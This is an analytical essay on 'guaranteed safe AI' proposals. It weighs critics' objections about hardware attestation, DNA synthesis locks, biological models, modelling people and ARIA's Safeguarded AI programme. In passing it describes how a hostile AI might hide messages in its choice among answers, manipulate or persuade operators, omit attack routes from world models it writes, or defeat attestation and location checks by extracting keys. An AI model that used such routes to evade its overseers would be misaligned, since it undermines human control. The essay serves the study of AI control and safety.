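Scale is another concern. A forum user, probably Steve Kommrusch, noted in a comment on chip design that designers already have strong reasons to make chips easy to verify, yet they prove only small parts correct and test the rest with random inputs. One proof, for a division circuit, took seven and a half hours of computing. Omohundro answered that the tools behind such proofs rely largely on brute-force search, and that engineers already have an argument in mind for why a chip works. He estimated that formalizing such an argument makes it only four to ten times as long.

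AI provers have improved since that exchange in 2024, which supports Omohundro's position on the digital layer but helps less with electrical effects that nobody has measured.

In *All of Steve Kommrusch's Comments + Replies*, Kommrusch wrote that he could imagine complex systems that use provably correct components but aren't provably correct as a whole. Omohundro agreed that people will probably build systems this way for some time, but added that every unproven aspect is a potential vulnerability.

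The last part of Omohundro's reply is to assume limits on what the adversary can do. Cryptographers do the same in many of their proofs, which take it as an axiom that certain calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. If the axiom is false, the proofs that depend on it no longer guarantee security. Omohundro therefore recommends relying on few assumptions, preferably standard ones that people have tested in many settings.

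Some limits on an adversary are much safer to assume than others. An engineer can measure how much power reaches a device or how often a program can access its memory, and a cleverer adversary gets no more of either. Assuming that nobody will find a faster way to break a code means assuming a limit on ingenuity, which is unwise when the adversary is an AI system that may be better at mathematics than the people who chose the code.

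### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Dickson's fifth challenge applies even if every layer of the model is right. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a valid proof that it can't produce dangerous sequences. The buyer still needs to know whether the proof describes the machine on the bench, which might have a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. To check, an inspector would need the full design and might have to take the machine apart, and that much access would create security risks of its own. With a chatbot, the user can't even see the machine. Dickson concludes that any such guarantee will need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

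A machine only has to stay within what its model allows, so demanding a perfect match is too strict. A slightly thicker wire usually does no harm. A deliberate backdoor can, and sampling is a weak defence against it. If 1% of a large batch of machines have one, an inspector who dismantles 300 machines at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if an attacker has altered a single machine out of 10,000, the same inspection has only a 3% chance of finding it.

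For software, the usual answer is remote attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the processor. When a program starts, the processor calculates a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with the key. A remote user can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the program in the proof. This partly answers Dickson's chatbot example, because the user no longer has to trust the company's claim about which program is running.

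The signature can be trusted only if the key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They recovered attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server, which let them forge reports. Intel and AMD regard such physical attacks as outside what their products protect against.

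That exclusion is reasonable for a customer renting a server from a company with no wish to cheat, but it is a serious gap when the purpose is to check on the server's owner. A government that wants to know what an AI developer is running has to consider that the developer has the machine, plenty of time and far more than $1,000.

Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that detects tampering and erases its keys before anybody can read them. Banks already use small security modules that do this. But engineers check that those modules are secure mainly by testing them, and a large AI server, with its cooling, cables and frequent repairs, is much harder to seal. A commenter pointed out that the secure chips in consumer devices aren't provably secure either, and are probably good enough only because few owners face a determined attacker.

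The same manifesto proposes AI chips that work only in permitted places, expire after a set time or can be switched off remotely. Such proposals are called hardware-enabled governance. Checking a chip's location is among the more practical ones, and in December 2025 Nvidia was reported to have built optional software that does this using the delay in messages between a chip and the company's servers.

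The delay limits how far away the responder can be, because a signal can't travel faster than light. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, whatever answered is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. However, if the owner has copied the chip's key, another machine near the server can answer in its place.

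## Biological and social outcomes

Two of the disasters that proponents most want to prevent, an engineered epidemic and mass manipulation, depend on how human cells and minds react. People didn't design cells or minds, so they can't even write down what these are supposed to do, as they can for chips.

Much of the argument has been about DNA synthesis machines. A user enters a sequence of letters, and the machine builds DNA with that sequence. Biologists rely on these machines for ordinary research, but someone could also use one to help make a dangerous virus.

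### Safe molecules and obedient machines

Tegmark and Omohundro describe a terrorist group that uses an AI system to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They want a check at every stage. AI systems that design molecules would release only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would not run without a proof of safety.

Such a proof could show either that a molecule will not hurt anybody, which is a claim about biology, or that the machine obeys a rule, such as making only sequences that a committee has approved. The second is a claim about a device, and it can be true even if the committee knows no biology.

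Dalrymple and colleagues make claims about both biology and devices. One of their examples is a "bioengineering agent" that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative limit. This claim is biological because the agent's world model is the relationship between molecular structure and disease. Elsewhere they list synthesis machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early tasks, which need no complex specification or world model.

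The critics mostly attacked the biological claim. Hatfield-Dodds read the 2023 manifesto as requiring "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and pointed out that biologists can't yet account for a large share of the RNA in the human body. Dickson quoted the passage about the bioengineering agent and argued that nobody could build its world model.

### Simulating a body

According to Dickson, the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single cell's life. They chose a bacterial cell with an artificially small set of genes because a human cell would have been too complicated.

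A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating all of them for five years would cover about five quintillion (5 × 10^18) times as much cell life as the 2022 simulation, even if human cells were as simple as the minimal one. The Illinois laboratory has since simulated the minimal cell's full cycle of about 105 minutes, which makes little difference to that number.

Dickson is clearly right that nobody will soon predict the course of a new disease this way, but a safety proof doesn't need that prediction if it can show that the disease never starts. Similarly, the engineer in the timber-drying room only had to show that the temperature stayed below a limit.

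### Testing whether a virus can enter a cell

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a test for whether a virus can infect people. A virus can't copy itself outside a cell, so one that can't get into human cells can't infect people. Ammann suggests modelling how each protein that the virus's genes code for interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, on a patch of membrane about 200 nanometres across. The virus passes the test if none of its proteins can help it enter a cell.

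This test takes far less work than simulating a body. If a virus has 10 proteins and human cells have about 3,000 kinds of protein on their surfaces, the test has to examine 30,000 pairs. It doesn't need to predict how often an infected person would cough. Ammann accepts that the test would also block some useful products, including some gene therapies, which use modified viruses to carry genes into cells.

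To be a sound over-approximation, however, the test has to cover every route to harm, and biologists know of several that it could miss. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a test that only compares proteins with proteins would miss this step, though a fuller model of the membrane could include it. Dengue viruses can enter some immune cells with the help of antibodies from an earlier infection. The antibody attaches to the cell, so the model also has to include what is in the blood.

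Other harms don't require a virus to enter human cells. Cholera bacteria stay in the gut and make people ill with a toxin. Some snake toxins act on the outside of cells. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a person's DNA. Foot-and-mouth disease rarely infects people, but the British outbreak of 2001 led to the slaughter of more than six million animals. Viruses also mutate, so one that passes the check today may have descendants that would fail it.

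Ammann's claim was only about whether a particular virus will infect a human, and most of these cases don't contradict it, but they show that passing the test is much weaker than being "provably safe for humans". Engineers could add a check for each known route to harm, but nobody can show that the list of routes is complete, and a model of the human body can omit many more things than a model of a room with a window.

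### How well programs predict protein interactions

Even for the route it covers, the test needs a program that almost never misses a real interaction. Programs that predict how proteins fit together have improved quickly, but their developers have mostly had other goals.

In 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that they had screened 200 million pairs of human proteins and predicted 17,849 interactions, and that they expected about 90% of these to be real. That implies about one false alarm per 112,000 pairs. At this rate, a harmless virus with 30,000 pairs to check would have about a three in four chance of passing, so the test would not simply reject every virus.

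According to a well-known 2009 estimate, there are about 130,000 direct interactions between human proteins. If that is roughly right, the screen found one in eight. This is an excellent result for biologists looking for new interactions to study, but a safety test that missed seven out of eight ways into a cell would be useless.

The researchers could find more interactions by accepting weaker evidence, but they would also get more false alarms. If the program wrongly flagged one pair in 10,000, a harmless virus with 30,000 pairs would have only a 5% chance of passing. The test would then reject nearly everything, much as the widened model of the drying room did.

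The figures for viruses are probably worse. The 2025 screen relied partly on traces that two proteins leave in each other's evolution, and these are usually weak or absent between a virus and its host. Antibodies and their targets pose a similar problem. In a 2025 test by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, a single run of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting molecular structures, failed on most such pairs. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs reported that a newer system made more than twice as many highly accurate predictions for antibodies. However, a higher average success rate does not set an upper limit on the chance of a miss.

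Ammann treats the test as the first part of a larger "civilisational immune system". Scientists would flag every protein that might help something enter a cell and prepare an antibody against each one. Synthesis machines would refuse a sequence only if no antibody worked. Monitoring stations would look for the flagged sequences in the environment, and clinics would make the right antibody when a station found one. This would let through more useful sequences, but the guarantee would then depend on the antibodies continuing to work. New variants of the Covid-19 virus had escaped every authorised antibody treatment in the United States by the end of 2022.

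Ammann says the scheme is beyond current capabilities and offers it as an illustration. It seems reasonable as a research goal, but it doesn't yet show that a sound and useful model of infection exists.

### A lock on the machine

In a comment below Ammann's reply, Omohundro has since described a much simpler goal, which was to ensure that a rogue AI system couldn't make any sequence that wasn't on a list of safe ones. He and Tegmark assumed such a list, which a biosafety board might draw up. He wrote that they "certainly weren't proposing" an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe for humans.

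This doesn't fit the manifesto's phrase about designs "provably safe for humans", which critics understandably took literally. But Omohundro's later proposal, made in the discussion below Dickson's essay, is far more practical. He suggested that a governing body could add a digital signature to each approved sequence, which the machine would check before starting. Formal methods can prove that a program never skips this check, and the proof requires no model of the human body.

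David Manheim, a policy researcher, made a related point in a comment on the same essay. He thought Dickson's criticism of the manifesto's more extreme claims was somewhat reasonable, but that Dickson had then treated the position paper as if it proposed the same thing. He quoted its line about machines that can't make certain pathogens. Manheim's objection is only partly fair to Dickson, since the bioengineering agent comes from the position paper too.

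Manheim's and Omohundro's versions have different gaps. A machine that blocks only listed pathogens will still make anything else, including a new pathogen. Exact matching is also too narrow, because many different DNA sequences code for the same protein. Useful screening therefore has to judge similarity, which brings some biology back into the specification. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could get past the screening software that DNA suppliers use. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

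A machine that makes only approved sequences avoids this problem, but somebody has to approve every sequence a biologist wants. There are about 10^120 possible sequences of 200 letters, so no board could list the harmless ones in advance. It would have to judge new requests as they came in, and would face the question that Dickson thinks nobody can answer with certainty. The following bound separates the two parts of the risk for any one harmful request:

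probability that the machine makes it ≤ probability that the board approves it + probability that the machine disobeys the board

Suppose the board wrongly approves one harmful request in 1,000, and a proof limits the lock's failure rate to one in a billion. About one harmful request in 1,000 will still succeed, and a better proof would hardly change that. But a machine with no lock makes every harmful sequence that anyone enters, so the lock and the board together reduce the risk a thousandfold. An attacker who can keep submitting requests will succeed more often, because he can look for the kind of request that the board misjudges.

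A proof that a DNA synthesizer "makes only approved sequences" would start from a false model of its chemistry, because synthesis is inexact. If each letter has a one in 500 chance of being wrong, only about 67% of 200-letter strands will match the requested sequence exactly. Random errors are very unlikely to turn a harmless sequence into a dangerous one, but the specification has to allow for them.

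Much of the disagreement about DNA disappears once the two claims are separated. Omohundro agrees with Dickson that nobody can currently tell which sequences are safe in complex cases, and says people should be very conservative in those cases. Dickson's objection that a buyer can't confirm which machine a proof describes still applies to the lock, as do the doubts about tamper-proof hardware. The two sides also still disagree about whether a conservative biological test is possible. Ammann believes AI progress could make one feasible, but no published work has settled this.

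### People as a set of possible behaviours

A committee cannot list and approve all the ways people might behave. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an early survey of the field's problems, called for models of people with guarantees on their predictive accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which allows a person many possible behaviours, and require the system to be safe for all of them.

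This works well when the danger depends on where people's bodies are. An international standard for machine safety assumes a person walks towards a machine at up to 1.6 metres per second. If a robot arm takes half a second to stop, it has to begin stopping while the person is at least 0.8 metres out of its reach. The engineer doesn't need to know why the person is walking there. It also worked for the aircraft-collision system, in which the pilot could do anything within certain limits on delay and acceleration.

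The approach works much less well when the harm results from what people decide to do. Suppose an AI system advises a worker who controls the heater in the drying room, rather than controlling it directly. If the model allows for any action by the worker, including leaving the heater on all night, the system fails the check whatever it advises, even if it gives no advice. If the model assumes that the worker always follows the advice, plenty of advice will pass, but the guarantee doesn't cover a worker who is tired or annoyed.

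The problem is worse if the AI system may be trying to manipulate the worker. Let B(m) be the set of actions the model allows the worker to take after message m. The message passes if nothing in B(m) leads to harm. If the engineer uses the same broad set for every message, the verifier has to accept all messages or reject all of them, so it can't distinguish a warning from a lie. To distinguish them, the engineer has to describe how each message changes what the worker might do. That requires a theory of persuasion, which nondeterminism was supposed to make unnecessary.

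A specification could instead forbid only the harm that the AI system causes. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal definitions of harm and causation that might help. But to apply them, the verifier has to compare what the worker does after the message with what he would have done without it. If the model allows him to do anything in both cases, the verifier can't determine whether the message made a difference.

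### Misinformation

Dickson asks how anyone could build a world model that shows whether a chatbot's answer will spread misinformation. The recipient might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger. The developer doesn't know which minds to model, let alone how to model them. Dickson adds that misinformation is hard to define, since a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context.

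Dalrymple and colleagues concede most of this in their position paper. They say that a robust definition of "harmful" advice would need a very detailed world model, because the effects of advice depend on so many facts. They suggest that one could instead forbid advice that the AI system itself believes to be harmful, but verifying this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm, such as the number of complaints, might fail once a capable system optimises against it, for instance by learning to give bad advice that people don't notice.

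As with DNA, a claim about a device is much easier to prove than a claim about a social outcome. A camera can sign its photographs so that anyone can check that a picture is unaltered. This is useful, but the signature doesn't show that the caption is true. Tegmark and Omohundro want a "proof of humanness" that would keep large numbers of persuasive bots out of the media. Such a proof might show that each account belongs to a person, but that person could still post text written by an AI system.

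Ammann largely agrees with Dickson here. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that formally specifying safety seems intractable. Ammann also calls it less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those people predictable as a group.

That exception covers a lot of ordinary engineering. Suppose a million households each have a 1% chance of running a kettle at a given moment. If they decide independently, about 10,000 kettles will be on, and the chance of more than 10,500 is below one in a million. A grid operator can rely on this bound without knowing about individual households.

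The calculation assumes that households act independently, so it fails when people act together. In July 1990, when England's World Cup semi-final against West Germany ended, demand on the British grid jumped by about 2,800 megawatts as viewers switched on appliances. Operators expected a surge because they knew the television schedule. An AI system that sends messages to millions of people could break the assumption of independence by synchronising them without publishing a schedule.

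### How much influence is safe

Ammann says that guaranteed safe AI is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, partly because they might model and exploit human psychology. A commenter, probably the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, singled out that ability as something the approach would not handle. The commenter, who did part of a PhD on generating programs automatically and generally likes formal verification, asked how one would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that AI systems won't exploit it.

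Another participant tried to answer with a method Ammann had proposed for preventing hidden messages. An AI system could hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. If the verifier also proves that only one correct answer exists, the system can only give that answer or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. The participant suggested assuming that people are safe from any attack of fewer than N bits, and letting them use the system at most N times.

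The idea has the right form because it limits influence without predicting how anybody thinks. But nobody knows a safe value for N, as the participant acknowledged. They added that the system might leak more bits through its response time or energy use, and that 1,000 hostile bits in a minute are probably more dangerous than the same number over a year.

Counting bits measures how many messages the system can choose from, which may have little to do with the effect of those messages. Suppose a city asks whether its water is safe to drink. The verifier can prevent a false "yes", but the system can still decline to answer, and that alone might cause a panic. A true and unique answer can also do harm. If someone asks which bank is about to fail, the correct name could start a run on that bank.

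The restriction would also exclude most of what people use AI systems for. A report in which the system can choose freely between two wordings in 100 places can convey up to 100 bits. Ammann suggests relaxing the uniqueness requirement to a limit on how much information the system's choice can carry, but a useful report would still need a high limit. The commenter asked what share of valuable work has provably correct and unique answers, and nobody in the discussion gave an estimate. The share is probably small, though it includes some important problems in mathematics and engineering.

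### Whether anyone can specify harm

These difficulties might be temporary, if better definitions and more data could eventually capture what people mean by harm. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that they can't. The argument treats the truth about harm as a random variable O and the AI system's specification as a variable I. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the truth is, in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much the specification reveals about it. Young's theorem holds that for any ambiguous or context-dependent concept outside the system,

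I(O; I) < H(O)

In words, the specification always leaves something out, however good the learning algorithm and however much data it has.

Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't add information about what the data describe. It gives only "less than or equal to", and the two sides can be equal. For example, a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and a note of how it landed captures all of it. The strict inequality holds only if the data never fully determine whether something is harmful. This is plausible, since two doctors with the same facts can disagree about whether a treatment is harmful, but it is an assumption about the concept of harm, and the theorem depends heavily on it.

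The theorem also matters less for safety than it seems to, because a specification can be incomplete without being dangerous. Suppose half of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. One specification blocks all 500 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones. Another blocks 400 of the harmful actions and none of the harmless ones. Each captures 0.61 of the one bit of uncertainty about whether an action is harmful. They therefore score the same on Young's proposed measure of alignment, the ratio I(O; I)/H(O), even though the second permits a fifth of the harmful actions and the first permits none.

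A proponent of guaranteed safe AI can therefore accept the theorem and aim for the first kind of specification. This works if people agree on a set of certainly harmless actions that is large enough to be useful, such as the synthesis machine's approved list. A chatbot has no comparable list, because almost any sentence could hurt someone in some context. Young's argument is strongest against a specification meant to encode everything people want, which Dalrymple and colleagues put at the top of their scale. It has little force against the hand-written rules for narrow properties further down.

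Young also reports a proof that even a simplified version of checking one's own interpretation of a set of rules is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This is a weaker objection to guaranteed safe AI because the result is about the hardest cases, and programs often solve large practical problems of this type. In the proposals, a separate verifier also checks the AI system's output, so they don't rely on the system to check its own understanding.

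*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the narrower claim that the weakness of specifications comes from *closure*, which means fixing them in advance. On this view, a list of approved sequences that a board keeps revising is better than a permanent definition of harm. But people revise a list after they notice a mistake, which could be too late if the mistake involves a pathogen.

Young's own solution is to limit what machines can physically do, such as how fast they move and how much force they apply. A circuit breaker, for example, trips when the current is too high, regardless of what the software does. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI would agree with this approach, which resembles the lock on the synthesis machine. But a limit on force would not constrain a system that acts only through words.

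### The domains that remain

Ammann's examples of good uses include electrical grids, supply chains, research and development processes, verified hardware and software, water supplies and transport. Each application would be narrow, but Ammann expects the same workflow to produce many of them, which together would cover a wide range of areas.

This list is more modest than the examples in the position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which include a medical system with a model of the human body and a "climate agent" whose interventions verifiably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. They describe some of their examples as ambitious and not yet realised. Neither the human body nor an ecosystem is a well-understood, closed domain.

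Even Ammann's domains are only partly closed. A supply chain includes shoppers, who emptied stores of toilet paper in early 2020 although factories were still making it. A guarantee might cover the warehouse software, or deliveries as long as demand stays within a stated range, but it could not ensure that nobody runs out.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use examples from closed domains to argue that guaranteed safe AI is feasible, but examples from open domains to argue that it is important. The examples here largely support that complaint. The programme seems urgent because of scenarios involving engineered viruses and AI systems that manipulate people, while the feasible proofs are about signatures, software and stopping distances.

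The proponents' best answer is that closed systems can limit damage in open ones, as in Omohundro's plan to secure infrastructure against AI attacks. One commenter replied that better software security would be great but isn't really an AI safety agenda. Another answered that security and AI safety are inseparable, because a developer's safety plan could fail if somebody stole its AI system. The second commenter seems right that security matters for AI safety, but it is only one necessary part of a solution.

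A proof about software also leaves out the operators. An AI system could shut down a power station with perfect software by persuading the people in charge to do it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to use persuasion, bribery and blackmail. For nuclear weapons and other dangerous facilities, they would take decisions away from small groups and have secure hardware enforce precise conditions for each action. People could change these rules only through a fixed procedure, such as a vote. The hardware could prove that a majority had voted for a change, but it couldn't rule out that the voters had been deceived.

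## Whether the models can be built

Even for the power grids and supply chains that Ammann considers suitable, someone has to write the world models. Specialists have mostly done this slowly and by hand, and proponents expect AI to speed it up. They need its help with finding proofs, writing the formal models that the proofs are about, and checking those models against the world. Dickson granted in 2024 that AI would probably help with the proofs, but thought that many of the greatest challenges lay in modelling and specification. Dickson added that the help would come too late if overcoming those challenges took a superintelligent AI.

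### Finding proofs

In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro wrote in *Provably Safe AI* that many researchers expected that in about two years AI systems would prove theorems at the level of people with PhDs. That forecast was about right. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The theorem means that a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question can't, on most random inputs, use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has been verified in Lean and that human experts have read and understood it.

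Progress can also be abrupt. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) describes a problem that had been open since 2016, about how fast the chance of winning many copies of a quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made little progress when Yuen tried it on the problem, but about a month later OpenAI had a proof.

Proofs about software matter more for guaranteed safe AI. Verifying the 9,300 lines of code in the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that by October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem had used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

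Results still vary a lot between proof languages. In a November 2025 talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI models given only a specification produced a program with a proof for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

Better provers can also get tighter bounds from a cautious model. In the discussion below the 2024 project list, Omohundro gave the example of x − x, where x may be anything from 0 to 1. A crude method treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1. A better one uses the fact that they are the same number and gives exactly 0. So some guarantees that look vacuous today may only need a cleverer proof.

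Another participant pointed out that large neural networks make small rounding errors that depend on the order of their calculations, and thought an adversary who controlled that order could steer a network into dangerous behaviour. If so, no prover can show that the network is safe, because it is not safe.

The proof checker also has to be correct. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026) describes a bug that a researcher used to produce a sham proof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Anyone who reviewed the proof could see the trick, and so could Claude. The post predicts that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers. One remedy is a verified checker, which the researcher's company uses.

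Dickson's concession about proofs has held up well. But the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture came with an exact statement, and nobody had to measure anything to write it. Before anyone can prove a theorem about the timber-drying room, somebody has to decide what to state in it about the heater, the door and the weather.

### Writing the models

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (January 2025) cited WorldCoder as early evidence that AI could help build the models. WorldCoder, a 2024 system, explores a simple simulated environment, writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do, and corrects the program when a prediction fails.

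Several similar systems followed. In GIF-MCTS (2024), a language model edits the program while a search procedure keeps the versions that best explain recorded events, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). In 2025, Lehrach and colleagues had a language model turn the written rules of games into programs that a conventional planner could use. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the approach is appealing because the program gives the same result every time and people can verify it, but the main drawback is that each program covers only one environment.

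A program can also pass its tests and still be wrong where it matters. Researchers usually accept one of these models if it correctly predicts what happens in randomly played games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that passing this test doesn't establish that the model is good enough to play with, and uses rare rules to study why. If a rule comes up once in 10,000 random moves, a test of 1,000 moves has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a strong opponent may bring it up in every game. The drying-room model that was wrong only above 48 °C had the same fault.

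The most direct evidence on accuracy comes from *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), a November study of 410 models that AI systems wrote on their first attempt. Some of the models described games with fixed rules, and others described open-ended social situations. Of 134 game models that ran properly, only 28 matched the researchers' reference model exactly. The median score for structure was 0.178, where 1 is a perfect match.

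The most common error was to add structure that the reference didn't have. An addition could be harmless if it only made the model allow more than the real system does, as in a sound over-approximation. But an added rule can also forbid something that really happens. The score penalises additions and omissions alike, so it doesn't measure how many of the models were unsafe to rely on. The researchers also think that when five AI systems all differ from the reference on the same game, the game probably has several reasonable descriptions.

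Such disagreement still matters for a guarantee. In the open-ended situations, 10 of 11 models by Claude included chance events, compared with 1 of 11 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In a model without chance, a plan is either certainly safe or certainly harmful. If the specification permits a 1% risk of harm, the same plan might therefore pass in one kind of model and fail in the other.

Physical scenes are harder than games. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) had AI systems write programs that build three-dimensional worlds in the graphics software Blender. On most tasks, the best agents' code ran nearly 100% of the time. For the weaker entries, the researchers had another AI repair any code that crashed. Many more programs then ran, but the quality of the worlds improved much less, since a program can run and still describe a physically incoherent world.

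Real data bring further errors. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) moved its method from invented worlds to laboratory data on proteins. It first described each mutation only by how it changed the protein's overall biochemistry, which made all the experiments look identical to the system. A model built on that description would have been useless even if every line of its code were correct. Restoring information about the surrounding sequence made the experiments distinguishable.

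Much engineering knowledge isn't in any dataset. ARIA's pharmaceutical supply chain team interviewed more than 80 professionals before building its mathematical models, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Goldhaber and Omohundro's project list includes a formal model of mechanical engineering, because many of that field's working practices have not been formalised.

Ammann doesn't want AI to do the modelling alone, since people would then be exposed to its mistakes and possibly to its scheming. Ideally, the models should stay fully auditable by humans. But AI increases the size of models much faster than the number of auditors. If a model contains a million assumptions and an expert can check 50 an hour, the audit takes 20,000 hours, or about ten working years. AI tools could flag doubtful assumptions, but the experts would then be relying on the tools to flag the right ones.

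### Checking them against the world

AI can do part of the checking using only a computer. It can compare a model with the scientific literature, look for contradictions, and derive surprising consequences from it for a person to judge. This answers some of the earlier worries about omissions. For example, a current AI system would very likely mention sunlight and open doors if asked what else might heat a drying room.

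It can't determine how much heat comes through this particular door. In the car-brake study, the engineers had to record another stop to learn that a software change had made their model unsound. Reasoning about old memory chips would not have shown how few accesses are enough to flip a bit in newer ones.

Measurement also takes time, and faster proving doesn't shorten it. At one trial a minute, a single drying room would take almost six years to complete the 3 million error-free trials that support an error rate of one in a million. Ten identical rooms would take about seven months, if they really were identical. AI may help choose more informative experiments or run more of them in parallel, but simulated trials can't replace real ones, because the simulator is another model that somebody has to check.

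ARIA's plans reflect this difficulty. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's updated thesis, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness in subjects such as climate, epidemics and the economy. Finding contradictions in a climate model would be useful to scientists, but a consistent model can still be wrong, as was the model of the heated room that left out the window.

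### Does dangerous planning require a model people could use?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that dangerous AI systems could not carry out complicated plans in an unpredictable world. This suggests that if such systems can exist, accurate world models can too.

Feedback can make a plan much more reliable than the argument implies. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and an AI system's attempt at each has an 80% chance of working. With one attempt per step, the whole plan succeeds about 1% of the time. If the system can see the results and make up to five independent attempts at each step, the plan succeeds more than 99% of the time, even if the system can't predict which attempt will work. Retries don't help a safety guarantee in the same way, because the first failure may be the disaster it was meant to prevent.

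An attacker also needs only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves. It takes much less knowledge to tell that one virus would spread than to tell which of all possible sequences are harmless.

Some plans do allow only one attempt. To disable several power grids at once, before anyone could react, an AI system would need to predict a good deal in advance. The argument is stronger here, and it counts against the view that systems like power grids are too complex to predict. But the knowledge might exist only inside a neural network, where nobody could audit it or work out how large its errors could be.

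Proponents could reply that a system with such knowledge can write it down. Tegmark conjectures in the 2025 talk that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as the network becomes more intelligent. If that is right, the most dangerous systems would also be the best at supplying models. The model-writing studies give this only weak support so far, since different AI systems often write different working models of the same game. A hostile system would also have a reason to leave out the route it meant to use, and people would have to find the omission some other way.

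The model must also describe a world with the AI system in it. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, so one should assume that conditions will change. They raise this as an objection to testing, but it applies equally to a world model fitted to past data.

### ARIA's programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was meant to test many of these hopes in practice. It has £59 million in funding, started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

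The plan had three technical areas. One would build the languages and software for writing models and checking proofs. In another, a non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use these tools. The third would apply the results to sectors such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Nine research teams joined it, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

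The modelling language is the most ambitious part. Engineers already use many notations, including differential equations for physical change and Petri nets for processes that run at the same time. ARIA wants a common foundation for expressing and combining all of them, with support for both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty without probabilities. Ammann's thesis compares the goal to the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the planned output is a dissertation-length definition of the languages. By September 2026, some of the theory projects had closed and others were still running.

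The programme then changed direction twice. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) why he had cancelled the machine-learning area. Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought AI companies would soon produce many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools.

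Later, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It said AI progress had disproved the original plan's assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, now the director, adds in the thesis that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple has stayed on as an adviser.

ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. A further call is open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate red team attacks each verified system. This is a good design because the attackers may find assumptions that the proofs leave out.

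ARIA's stated reasons for the cancellation do not include a failure of physical modelling. It let the first-phase projects finish, still names energy grids and supply chains as possible demonstrations, and may open another call for applications in 2027. But the cancelled phase would have been the programme's best test of the objection that proofs concern only models. The new projects mainly test whether AI can verify software and hardware designs, something few of the critics doubted.

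### Vaporware and the record so far

In the discussion below Ammann's reply in early 2025, Hatfield-Dodds called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", a product that its makers announce but never deliver. Another participant thought this unfair because the position paper was less than a year old, ARIA and others were funding projects that would serve as tests, and no researcher the participant knew of had promised significant projects in 2024. The participant said several researchers had chosen to do conceptual work first and wait for better AI tools.

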